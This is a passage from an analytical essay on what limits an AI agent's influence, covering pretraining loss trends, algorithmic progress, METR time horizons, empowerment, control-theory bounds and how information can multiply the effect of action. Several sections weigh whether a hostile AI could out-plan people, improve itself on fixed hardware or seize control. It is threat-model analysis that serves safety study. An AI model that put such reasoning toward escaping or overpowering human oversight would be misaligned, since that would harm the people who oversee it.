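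But a narrow gap in loss need not mean a narrow gap in what the models can do. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists OpenAI's own loss figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce major results in mathematics. The typical chance given to the right next token (a word or part of a word) therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Nobody would guess from those percentages alone that the last model could do research mathematics and the first could not. Gundlach and colleagues themselves make an exception for competitive settings, where a small difference in skill can decide who wins.

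More training compute usually adds information about the world as well as processing, because larger training runs normally use more text. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, estimate that an average worker reads or hears about 2 million tokens a year. At that rate, a person would need half a million years to take in a trillion tokens of training text. A model that needs little live input may therefore be relying on the very large amount of text it was trained on.

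### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models, which are models that have been pretrained but not trained further. It measured them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most methods in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large amount of data. On this view, loss is the best single measure of progress.

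Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the earlier rate, but takes about one at the later rate. Techkoll reports that other ways of fitting the trend give a ratio between four and ten.

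OpenAI's chart shows loss against date, so what looks like the opposite of diminishing returns may partly reflect better algorithms. The power law describes what happens when compute grows and the algorithms stay the same. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help separate the effects of compute and algorithms.

The acceleration may also be partly catching up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. According to gw, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research in a few months. If so, the recent rate combines ordinary progress with a backlog, and should slow once the backlog is gone. This seems at least as plausible as a lasting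 sevenfold acceleration, and the two explanations imply different losses for 2027. Some of the apparent acceleration could also come from how loss was measured. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, and that the sample of code is small.

OpenAI's models improved greatly during the flat years from 2023 to 2025, which shows how much the measure leaves out. Mowshowitz attributes almost all of the improvement to training after pretraining and to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes a similar point about pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. This loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a developer rewards a model for solving problems. According to Techkoll, Kaplan concluded that large-scale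 reinforcement learning greatly increased capabilities while hardly changing loss.

The reverse happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly but two indices that combine many capability tests showed no matching acceleration. According to Techkoll, METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, and that this can raise test scores without a change in loss. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits both periods. Predicting one token well and using thousands of tokens to solve a problem are separate parts of processing capacity.

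### Better algorithms

A better algorithm gets the same result from less compute, or a better result from the same compute. Kaplan writes that most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years has come from algorithmic progress. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were the most capable in the world at the time. Outsiders have usually overestimated how much compute went into training these models. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

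These statements are compatible if researchers need compute to find good algorithms. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, gives evidence that they do. Josephson's team added known improvements to a small language model with 165 million parameters and calculated how much more compute the model would have needed to reach the same loss without them. Three improvements that work at any scale were together equivalent to 3.5 times as much compute. A fourth, multi-query attention, brought no gain in training at that size, although developers of much larger models rely on it to save memory. Drawing on published work, the team estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives a gain of 10 to 50 times, but only at large scale. Josephson estimates that such scale-dependent improvements account for perhaps 99% of all algorithmic gains so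 far.

The experiments covered only one small model, and the large figures come from the literature. But if the general pattern holds, an AI system confined to its present hardware would find it harder to improve itself than past progress suggests, because it could not test ideas that help only at larger scale.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this argument but expects the effect to be small. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, so the new algorithms seem 3.3 times as efficient. Part of that gain comes from the larger scale. To remove that part, the company could use the new algorithms to train a model with only 10²⁵ operations. If the old algorithms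 would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that model, the gain at fixed scale is 2.5 times, which is still large. The correction stays modest as long as companies compare algorithms at least once a year, before compute has grown very much.

The pace of self-improvement depends on the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. In the models Davidson discusses, an AI system that does its own research on fixed hardware improves faster and faster if this ratio is above one, and its progress slows down if the ratio is below one. Only AI companies have the data to calculate the ratio properly, and Davidson asks them to publish it.

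Algorithms have limits. No algorithm can bring the loss below *E*, and no rule can control the linear cart better than the best *L* and *K*. On a simple task, an algorithm may reach its limit early. Once the planner always finds the quickest loading order, further improvements can only reduce the computation it uses.

### More computation on each task

A reasoning model can spend minutes or hours on one problem, trying an approach, noticing a mistake and starting again. The extra time helps most when the model can check its own progress, for example by running a program's tests. It doesn't help when the model needs a fact that isn't in anything it has read or sensed. Gundlach and colleagues find diminishing returns here too, since each equal gain in performance requires multiplying the computation.

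METR's best-known measure of ability is the *time horizon*, the length of software task at which a model succeeds half the time. METR defines a task's length as the time skilled people take to do it, so the model itself may finish much sooner or later. The time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, was 4 hours and 50 minutes, a figure discussed in episode 47 (2026) of the podcast AXRP.

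METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* reports that this estimate was revised in early 2026 to about 3.5 months for recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year. At that rate, a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes would grow to about 48 hours of work within a year. A later update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also warns that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

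The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for AI. A tenfold increase in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

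In a simple model, small improvements in processing could produce such large gains in task length. An agent that makes a fatal mistake in 1% of steps has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. If it makes one in only 0.1% of steps, it has an even chance of finishing 693. Raising its accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% therefore makes the tasks it can do ten times as long. An agent that can notice and repair its mistakes can do even longer tasks.

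Developers increased the computation per task at about the same time as they began heavy reinforcement learning, so it's hard to say which did more. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress on three measures accelerated in that period, but not on a fourth, a test that allows only five attempts and no external tools. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) observes that the rate of progress on Epoch's index roughly doubled once for OpenAI, in 2024, and once for Anthropic, in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same one-time boost from large-scale reasoning training at different times. If that is right, neither change is evidence that progress keeps accelerating.

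### More copies and higher speed

A developer can run many copies of a trained model at once. If each copy has a 1% chance of solving a problem, and the attempts are independent, a hundred copies have a 63% chance of solving it and five hundred have a 99% chance. Running more copies helps only if a single copy has some chance of success and somebody can recognise the right answer. Copies of one model also tend to share its blind spots, so their attempts are less independent than those of different people.

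Barak and Edelman think that the number of thinkers matters more than the quality of each one. They compare intelligence with computation, where any machine above a fairly low threshold of complexity can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. Beyond that threshold, the resources of the whole system set the limit. They say something similar happened to humanity, whose economy has grown 10,000-fold since the scientific revolution because people with the same brains learned to share knowledge. But the comparison ignores time, and a machine that would eventually find a proof may be too slow to be useful.

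Copies can't divide up work in which each step depends on the last. If a tenth of a job has to happen in sequence, even a million copies can finish it at most ten times as fast as one copy. Higher speed helps with sequential thinking but doesn't speed up the rest of the world. An arm in the warehouse takes 60 seconds to move a box. If the planner thinks for one second before each move, making the planner a thousand times as fast shortens the cycle from 61 seconds to about 60.

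### Planning in an unpredictable world

Barak and Edelman argued in a 2022 essay against the idea that superior intelligence would let an AI system take control from humanity. They accept that AI will surpass people in many technical fields, but doubt that it will do so in long-range strategy. They compare such strategy with weather forecasting, where complex models lose their advantage over simple ones as forecasts reach further ahead. They argue that companies and countries are similarly unpredictable because they involve many people who are each hard to predict. On this view, extra processing helps most at intermediate time horizons, and an AI would be more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive.

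Barak and Edelman's evidence about people comes from the Swedish army's cognitive tests. Male doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 above it, although they earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman say that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders should come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the average.

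This is the weakest part of the argument. In the same data, chief executives' scores rise with company size, from 0.4 standard deviations above average in the smallest group to 0.6 and then 0.85 in the larger ones, which suggests that ability keeps helping, or at least that companies select for it. Boards also choose leaders for experience, contacts and temperament, so chief executives' average score is a poor guide to what more intelligence would add. And people differ within a fairly narrow range, so even if more intelligence added nothing within that range, this would be weak evidence about a system far outside it.

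The comparison with weather is stronger, because the limits on prediction apply however intelligent a system is, but strategy rarely requires a ten-year forecast. Like the pinball player, a company can act, look at the result and plan again. Better processing can help a little each time, and small advantages accumulate. If a firm grows 1% more each week than a rival that starts at the same size, it will be about 68% larger after a year, even though neither could have predicted the year's events. One commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay adds that its argument fails if an AI system has even one strategy that people could not match.

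Barak and Edelman also expected long-range planning to be hard to train. If a model gets its reward only at the end of a task, and each step has some chance of leading to a dead end, its chance of getting the reward shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. With a 1% chance of a dead end at each step, a 1,000-step task succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. The mathematics is correct, but the chance per step can fall. At 0.1%, the same task succeeds 37% of the time, which gives the model plenty to learn from. Progress in reinforcement learning and the growth of time horizons suggest that this obstacle is much smaller now than it was in 2022. Their claim that hardware would set hard limits on self-improvement through software also looks weaker now, at least if Kaplan is right about where recent gains came from.

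The results in mathematics do not refute Barak and Edelman's main argument. They expected AI to excel at work that others can evaluate on its own merits, and a proof is an ideal example. Proofs can involve very long chains of reasoning, but the rules never change, nothing happens by chance, and a checker can test each step. Success at proofs is therefore poor evidence that the same model could plan a political campaign.

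They also argue that a hostile AI system would face people with AI tools of their own, so it would have an advantage only in what those tools could not supply. They expect tools with short-term goals to supply nearly everything. That seems plausible for checking software or forecasting next month's sales. It is less certain for strategy if the advantage there comes from making many quick decisions in a row, because people who stop to review each suggestion act less often than a system that carries out its own.

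## Output: how many different effects an agent can bring about

However quickly and well a planner decides, it can only choose among the actions it has. Empowerment, the capacity of the channel from those actions to the agent's own later observations, measures in bits the range of results they can have. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, define it as

empowerment = max *I*(*A*;*S*)

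- *A* is a sequence of *n* actions that the agent fixes in advance.
- *S* is the sensor reading after the last action.
- The maximum covers every possible way of choosing the sequence, with any probabilities.

Empowerment is a maximum over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, so it measures the agent's potential influence, whatever the agent actually does. Klyubin and colleagues compare the calculation to removing the agent's controller and studying the body that remains.

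### A robot on a small grid

Suppose a robot stands on a walled three-by-three grid. At each step it can move one cell north, south, east or west, or stay put, and afterwards it sees which cell it is in. If every move works, its empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells it can reach. From the centre it can reach five cells in one step, which gives log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into a wall, so it can reach only three cells and has 1.58 bits.

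With two steps the robot has 25 possible sequences, but from the centre they lead to only nine cells, so its empowerment is 3.17 bits, while choosing among 25 sequences takes 4.64 bits. The gap grows with longer sequences. Salge and colleagues describe a maze of 100 cells in which a robot has 3,125 sequences of five steps. Its empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits in the most confined cell, where it can reach 11 cells, to 5.52 bits in the best-connected one, where it can reach 46. Extra time adds little empowerment in open space. Without walls, a robot can reach 61 cells in five steps and 221 in ten, which increases its empowerment by less than two bits.

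Unreliable moves reduce empowerment. Suppose that in the small grid one move in ten fails and leaves the robot where it was. If the robot starts in the centre and is still there afterwards, it may have chosen to stay or tried to move and failed. Its empowerment falls from 2.32 to 1.92 bits, equivalent to about 3.8 reliable options instead of five. If half the moves fail, it falls to exactly 1 bit. Half the time, the final cell identifies which of the four moves the robot chose, which is worth 2 bits, and the other half it gives no information.

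In less simple cases, a computer can find the maximum with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. It starts with every action equally likely, then repeatedly raises the probability of the actions whose results differ most from the average. When half the moves fail, the probability of staying falls to zero, because staying has the same result as a failed move.

### Why empowerment depends on sensing

Now suppose every move works again, but the robot does not know which of the nine cells it starts in. It still sees where it ends up. If it finishes in the top row, it may have moved north, or it may have started there and run into the wall. The best it can do is choose among the four moves with equal probability. All nine final cells are then equally likely, which gives 3.17 bits of uncertainty. If we know the robot tried to move north, the bottom row is impossible and the top row is twice as likely as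 the middle one. That leaves 2.50 bits of uncertainty, so the robot's empowerment is only 0.67 bits. A robot with the same motors on the same grid that knows its starting cell has an average empowerment of 1.85 bits over the nine cells.

An agent that remembers its past moves and readings can often work out where it is, and so recover some of this loss. Klyubin and colleagues propose a small program that compresses this history into the few distinctions that affect what the agent's actions will do. Better processing can therefore increase empowerment, even though the definition ignores how the agent usually chooses its actions.

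If the robot could not see its final cell either, its empowerment would be zero, although it would still move. Salge and colleagues describe a less extreme case, in which a robot can push a box standing in the middle of a grid. If the robot cannot see the box, its empowerment is the same everywhere, as if there were no box. Seeing the box raises the robot's empowerment near it, because two routes to the same cell may leave the box in different places. The robot can bring about the same states of the world in both cases. If the box is fixed to the floor, seeing it does not change the robot's empowerment.

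Empowerment can never exceed the logarithm of the number of action sequences or the logarithm of the number of different sensor readings, whichever is smaller. Using it as *O* in the product *W* = *I* × *P* × *O* would therefore count sensing twice, once in *I* and again in *O*. A measure of output alone would count the states of the world that the agent can bring about, whether or not it can sense them.

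### The law of requisite variety

An agent may need many different actions just to keep one thing constant. Suppose parcels in the warehouse can reach a scanner at any of 12 angles, 30 degrees apart, and the scanner can only read a label that faces it. An arm that can turn a parcel by any multiple of 30 degrees can make every label face the scanner. If the arm can turn parcels only by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, it has four responses to 12 starting angles, so the parcels will end up at three or more different angles whatever rule it follows.

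W. Ross Ashby, an early researcher in cybernetics, called this principle the **law of requisite variety**. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives it as

*V*(*E*) ≥ *V*(*D*) − *V*(*R*) − *K*

- *V*(*E*) is the variety of the outcomes, here the logarithm of the number of different angles at which parcels reach the scanner.
- *V*(*D*) is the variety of the disturbances, log₂ 12 = 3.58 bits.
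- *V*(*R*) is the variety of the responses, log₂ 4 = 2 bits.
- *K* is the variety that the system absorbs without any response.

With *K* = 0, at least three angles remain, or 1.58 bits of variety. A scanner that can read labels up to 30 degrees off centre would treat those three angles as one. *K* would then be 1.58 bits, and the arm with four turns would be enough.

The law assumes that the same response to two different disturbances leaves two different results, but some actions produce the same result for different disturbances. A guide rail that pushes every parcel straight corrects all 12 angles with one action, and an "off" button leaves a lamp off whether or not it was on. Counting an agent's actions can therefore underestimate what it can control.

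The law fits with the Touchette-Lloyd theorem, which limits control to a blind baseline plus the information that the action carries about the state of the world. A choice among *m* actions carries at most log₂ *m* bits. With four turns, the arm therefore gets at most 2 bits of control above the baseline, even with a perfect camera and planner. More arms raise this limit because their choices combine. Ten arms with four turns each have about a million joint responses, or 20 bits.

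### Placing objects through a slow link

An arm with all 12 turns still fails if parcels arrive faster than it can turn them. In an example from billjackson7, speed is the only problem. A robot has to arrange ten objects on an 8 by 8 grid, and its control signal is a single 0 or 1 each second. Each object needs a 3-bit row and a 3-bit column, so the whole arrangement takes 10 × 2 × 3 = 60 bits and at least 60 seconds. If vibration makes objects drift out of place within about ten seconds, the robot can never complete the arrangement, however intelligent it is.

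The number of bits needed depends on the task. If the ten objects are interchangeable, 38 bits are enough to specify the arrangement. Correcting a small drift also takes less information than placing an object from scratch. If each object moves to one of the four neighbouring cells every ten seconds, 2 bits specify which way to push it back. The robot then needs 20 bits every ten seconds to keep all ten objects in place, or 2 bits a second instead of 6. That is twice what the link can carry, so billjackson7's conclusion still holds, but by a much smaller margin. A planner that describes its corrections in as few bits as possible could manage with a slower link than its designers expected.

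### The data-rate theorem

In some systems, such as a broom balanced on a hand, the disturbance comes from the system itself because any small error grows. The **data-rate theorem** gives the minimum data rate a link needs to keep such a system under control.

Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, study the simplest case:

*x*′ = *ax* + *z* − *u*

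Here *x* is the distance from the target, *a* is the factor by which *x* grows at each step, *z* is random noise and *u* is the correction. One device measures *x* exactly, but it can send only one of *M* messages per step to another device that applies the correction. This describes an agent with perfect senses but a limited connection to its motors.

Suppose *a* is 1.5, the noise is never larger than 1, and *x* is known to lie within 20 of the target. One bit per step is enough:

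1. The agent sends the sign of *x*. If it is positive, *x* lies between 0 and 20.
2. Without a correction, growth would take *x* to somewhere between 0 and 30. The motor subtracts 15, which leaves it between −15 and 15.
3. Noise widens this to 16 on either side, which is less than the original 20.

Repeating these steps reduces the range to 13, then 10.75, and eventually to about 4. If *a* is 2.5 instead, *x* grows to between 0 and 50, and subtracting 25 leaves it between −25 and 25 before noise, which is a wider range than at the start. One bit is no longer enough, but three messages are, because they cut the range into thirds. In general, each step multiplies the range by *a*, and *M* messages can divide it by at most *M*. Kostina and colleagues prove that the smallest number of messages that works is *a* rounded down to a whole number, plus one.

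The proof also covers noise that is occasionally very large, which would make the simple method fail. The agent mostly sends the sign of *x*, but at fixed times it uses its one bit to report whether *x* is still within the expected range. If it isn't, the two devices search wider and wider ranges until they find it. An earlier method for normally distributed noise needed one more message, so for *a* = 1.5 better coding reduced the requirement from three messages to two, the minimum any coding can achieve.

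If the number of messages can vary from step to step, the link needs an average of about log₂ *a* bits per step, or 0.58 for *a* = 1.5. When a linear system without noise is unstable in several directions, the smallest capacity is the sum of the logarithms of all the growth factors above one, according to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019). A system whose errors double in one direction and quadruple in another needs 1 + 2 = 3 bits per step. Directions in which errors shrink by themselves need none. For systems with one variable, *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* proves that the capacity of a noisy link must also be at least the logarithm of the growth factor.

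How fast an agent must send corrections depends on the world rather than on the agent. If the lean of a stack of boxes doubles every quarter of a second, the stack needs corrections at 4 bits a second. An agent that can send only 1 bit a second will drop it, but the same agent could control a stack whose lean doubles every two seconds.

### How fast people and language models produce output

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits of information a second. Its basic example is a skilled typist who copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. How hard the typist hits each key doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text.

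| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Playing Tetris at a high level | 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |

The senses take in far more information than a typist uses. Zheng and Meister estimate that one colour-sensitive cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits a second, and the 6 million such cells in one eye about 1.6 billion. That is roughly 100 million times what the typist uses.

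Slow hands do not seem to be the main limit on how fast people act. People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded first study it, then spend about the same time turning it. If movement were the limit, the turning should take much longer. Zheng and Meister therefore predict that a brain implant would not let a healthy person communicate much faster than a telephone does. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, expects such implants to bring real gains at first and smaller ones later, but notes that all existing measurements come from people using their natural bodies. Nobody has measured how fast plans form inside the brain.

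The figure of 10 bits also leaves out much of what the body does. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but pointed out that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates.

Machines can act faster than this. Zheng and Meister note that developers must slow StarCraft programs to a human rate of action before the programs may play against people, and they expect future machines to work at thousands of bits a second. For language models, we can make a rough estimate from OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, in which a loss of 0.76 corresponds to 1.1 bits per token of OpenAI's code. At an illustrative speed of 100 tokens a second, a model writing that kind of code would produce about 110 bits a second, 11 times as much as the typist.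 A person reading at 28 to 45 bits a second could not keep up.

A thousand copies of an agent would together produce about 110,000 bits a second if they all wrote different programs, but no more than a single copy if they all wrote the same one. The output of real copies falls somewhere between these two amounts.

### Why bits are a poor measure of consequences

Bits measure how many options an agent can choose between, regardless of how much those options differ. Suppose a program can either open a dam's gate or keep it shut. If the program can see whether the gate is open, its empowerment is 1 bit, less than that of the robot in the corner of the small grid, but opening the gate could flood a valley. A program that writes random characters to a file nobody reads can produce millions of bits without affecting anything outside the computer.

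When an agent causes a flood by opening a dam, it only releases the water, and the flood's force comes from the water already stored. Jiang describes something similar in human behaviour. A person solving a Rubik's cube makes only a few decisions a second, such as which face to turn next. Trained movements, the sense of touch and the cube's mechanism turn each decision into a precise action. Language works this way too, because a few words can refer to a great deal that speaker and listener already know. Zheng and Meister suggest that a paralysed person could control a robotic exoskeleton with a few spoken words if the machine predicted what the person was likely to want.

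The same effect weakens the limit on billjackson7's robot. The robot needs 60 bits because any of about 2⁶⁰ arrangements might be the right one. If the arm already stores the arrangement, one bit is enough to start it. If the arm also has its own camera and a program for correcting drift, it can keep the objects in place without further messages. The limit therefore applies only to information that must cross the link during the task. An agent might send such a program over the link, if the receiving machine accepts programs. At 1 bit a second, a program of a million bits would take about 12 days to arrive.

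Measuring consequences also requires knowing how much the possible outcomes differ in something that matters, such as money, lives or the agent's own goals. For the dam, that difference is enormous even though the choice is only 1 bit. The number of bits is more useful for judging how precisely an agent can steer, though bits per minute matter more than bits per choice. An agent that can only open or shut the gate cannot pick a water level in one move. But if it can choose again every few minutes, it can keep the reservoir close to any level it wants, as long as enough water flows in and the gate can let it out fast enough.

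## When information multiplies the effect of action

An agent that can see what it is acting on usually has more influence than a blind agent with the same controls. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, asked how many bits of optimization one bit of observation can unlock, and conjectured that the answer was at most one. If so, input would add to influence in small fixed amounts, however powerful the agent's means of action. But if one bit can unlock many, a slightly better view of the world could greatly increase the influence of an agent that already has powerful tools.

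The answer depends on what counts as a bit of optimization. Wentworth's definition measures how well an outsider could read the agent's goal from the result:

1. The agent receives a goal *G*, a long string of random bits.
2. It observes *O*, a fact about the world that has nothing to do with the goal.
3. It chooses an action *A*, which may depend on both.
4. The action and the fact together produce an outcome *Y*.
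5. An outsider sees *Y*, but not *O*, and tries to work out *G*.

The score is the highest mutual information *I*(*G*;*Y*) that any way of choosing actions can achieve. An agent that can bring about any one of eight outcomes scores 3 bits, because its choice of outcome can convey three bits about its goal. Like empowerment, the score is a channel capacity, but here the agent may look before it acts and somebody else observes the result.

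### Cases where one bit adds one bit

Wentworth's first example is the lamp with a switch that reverses it. The outcome is the exclusive-or of the action and the observation, meaning it is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. Whatever a blind agent does, the lamp ends up on half the time, so the outsider learns nothing about the goal and the agent scores 0 bits. An agent that sees the lamp can leave it on or off as the goal requires, and scores 1 bit. Observing one bit therefore raises the score by one bit, the most the conjecture allows.

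Radio links with ordinary noise follow the same rule. Merhav (2020), in *On Error Exponents of Encoder–Assisted Communication Systems*, studies a sender with a helper who sees the noise before it affects the signal. This could happen if the "noise" is a neighbouring transmitter's message and a cable connects the two transmitters. The helper can describe the noise to the sender at *R* bits per symbol, and the receiver gets no help. For Gaussian noise, which follows the bell curve, Lapidoth and Marti had proved that the capacity is

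*C* = *C*₀ + *R*

where *C*₀ is the capacity without help. If the signal has three times the power of the noise, *C*₀ is 1 bit per symbol, and 2 bits of help raise the capacity to 3.

The helper is most useful when it describes the noise on a few symbols precisely, rather than all the noise roughly. Over 1,000 symbols it can send 2,000 bits, so it can describe the noise on ten symbols with 200 bits each. The sender subtracts this noise in advance, so those ten symbols arrive almost exactly as intended and can each carry about 200 bits. The other 990 symbols still carry 1 bit each, which makes the total about 2,990 bits. The total gets closer to 3,000 as the helper concentrates on a smaller share of the symbols. Merhav shows that the system behaves much as if a second, noiseless link with a capacity of *R* ran beside the first.

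In both examples, the world adds an unknown disturbance to the agent's action. If the agent learns part of the disturbance, it can cancel that part, and the gain is as large as the part it knows.

### A channel behind a password

Wentworth's conjecture fails when the unknown fact determines whether the action has any effect. Suppose a channel can carry a million bits, but only if the agent also enters a random 50-bit password. The outcome is the agent's message if the password is right and a string of zeros if it is wrong.

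An agent that has to guess the password succeeds once in 2⁵⁰ attempts, or about once in a quadrillion. Its capacity is therefore about 2⁻⁵⁰ × 1,000,000 bits, roughly a billionth of a bit per attempt. An agent that knows the password has a capacity of a million bits. Observing the password's 50 bits thus adds almost a million bits of capacity, or about 20,000 for each bit observed.

An agent that has seen part of the password can guess the rest, and each further bit it sees doubles its chance of guessing correctly.

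| Password bits seen | Chance of being right | Capacity per attempt (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2⁵⁰ | about a billionth |
| 10 | 1 in 2⁴⁰ | about a millionth |
| 20 | 1 in 2³⁰ | about a thousandth |
| 30 | 1 in 2²⁰ | 0.95 |
| 40 | 1 in 1,024 | 977 |
| 49 | 1 in 2 | 500,000 |
| 50 | certain | 1,000,000 |

The first 30 bits together add less than one bit of influence, and the last bit alone adds half a million. The capacity here is the chance of a right guess times the size of the channel, so doubling the size of the channel doubles the agent's influence, however many bits it has seen. But the chance of a right guess grows exponentially with the number of bits seen, so the capacity doesn't follow *W* = *I* × *P* × *O*, in which doubling the input only doubles the influence.

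Observing a single bit can have a large effect even without a long password. Suppose the agent enters a 1,000-digit binary number, and a hidden fair coin decides whether the machine accepts odd or even numbers. The outcome is the agent's number if the machine accepts it and zero otherwise. An agent that has seen the coin can put its message in the first 999 digits and set the last digit to whichever value the machine will accept, so it can convey about 999 bits. An agent that hasn't seen the coin loses half its messages, whatever it sends, so its capacity is about 500 bits, roughly 499 fewer than with that one bit of observation.

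This multiplication has a limit. If an agent has a capacity of *C* bits, one more yes-or-no observation can raise it to at most 2*C* + 2. To see why, suppose an agent sees the answer to a yes-or-no question before it acts. Part of its capacity comes from the occasions when the answer is yes and the rest from those when it is no, so one of the two parts is at least half the total. An agent that can't see the answer can always act as if it were the one that gives the larger part. It then gets that part minus at most 1 bit, because the outsider doesn't know on which occasions the guess was right. The uninformed agent's capacity is therefore at least half the informed agent's, minus 1, which gives the limit.

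The coin and the last bits of the password come close to this limit. The limit also means that a single yes-or-no observation can't make an agent with almost no influence very powerful. Reaching that level takes a long series of observations, unless the agent is already powerful.

### Why the additive theorem still holds

The Touchette-Lloyd theorem limits what information can add to a blind agent's achievement to the amount of that information. It resembles the conjecture that the password refutes, but it measures a different quantity and compares the agent with a much stronger blind agent than the conjecture does.

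The theorem measures how predictable an agent can make the outcome, while Wentworth's score measures how many different outcomes the agent can choose between. The two give different results if the lamp has an "off" button as well as the reversing switch. A blind agent can press "off" every time and remove the whole bit of entropy, so by the theorem's measure seeing the lamp adds nothing. But the blind agent can't reliably turn the lamp on and can only leave that to chance, so it scores only 0.32 bits on Wentworth's measure, compared with 1 bit for an agent that sees the lamp. Similarly, a blind agent in the password game can make the outcome perfectly predictable by sending a message of all zeros.

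The difference in baselines is easier to see if the password protects a store that already holds a million random bits. The agent can overwrite these bits only if it enters the right password. A blind agent that always enters the same password removes about a billionth of a bit of entropy on average. An agent that sees the 50-bit password can always overwrite the store with zeros. This removes a million bits of entropy, which looks like a clear violation of the theorem.

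The password example is consistent with the theorem because the blind term *B* also covers starting distributions in which the password is certain to be the one the blind agent always enters. The blind agent then removes a million bits too, so *B* is a million bits. The theorem therefore allows an agent with 50 bits of information to remove up to 1,000,050 bits, and the agent in the example removes fewer.

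Touchette and Lloyd's 2004 proof relies on this generous baseline because what an agent sees narrows the set of starting states on which it uses each action. Their 2000 paper stated more loosely that each bit an agent gathers removes at most one bit more than control without that information. A reader could easily take this as a comparison with a blind agent in the same situation, but on that reading it is false, and the store is a counterexample.

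The generous baseline also makes the theorem less useful. *Proof Explained*, a guide to the result, uses it to infer what an agent knows from what it achieves. If the agent removes more entropy than *B*, the mutual information between its actions and the world must be at least the difference. This works well for the lamp with only a reversing switch, where *B* is zero. For the store, an agent that knows the password removes exactly *B* bits, so the test can't show that it knows anything. Where the world contains strong locks, the additive limit is true but is a poor guide to what a piece of information is worth.

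### Where the locks come from

Critics of the password example object that it is artificial. In nature, one exact 50-bit action rarely has a million-bit effect. On this view, the multiplication only exists where somebody has already built a lock, and the builder is responsible for most of the effect. For example, a switch that opens a hundred doors at once lets its user choose between two states of the building, which is 1 bit, and the rest of the effect is due to the person who wired the doors.

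The point about the switch is right, but it doesn't fully answer the password example. The password holder can send any million-bit message through the channel the builder supplied, rather than just choosing between two prepared outcomes, so the choice of message is the agent's.

Locks are possible in an informal model that represents the whole world as a tape of bits changing by reversible rules. This counts against another version of the objection, which is that locks may be impossible because the basic laws of motion are reversible, meaning that they never destroy information. In the model, a rule such as "if these two bits match, swap those two" is reversible, and an agent that controls one bit of the first pair can use it as a lock. If the world's only basic operation works on three bits at a time, applying this rule takes three operations. It also uses up two bits that started in a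 known state, much as an engine uses up fuel.

The model also shows that, besides the password, the agent needs to know that the lock exists and how it works. On a tape of about a billion positions, giving the address of one position takes 30 bits. A full list of the operations that swap a million bits into place, with four addresses per operation, would take 120 million bits, far more than the agent gains. But the operations follow a regular pattern, which a short loop can describe in about 140 bits. Including the 50-bit password, the agent needs about 190 bits of knowledge to gain a million bits of control.

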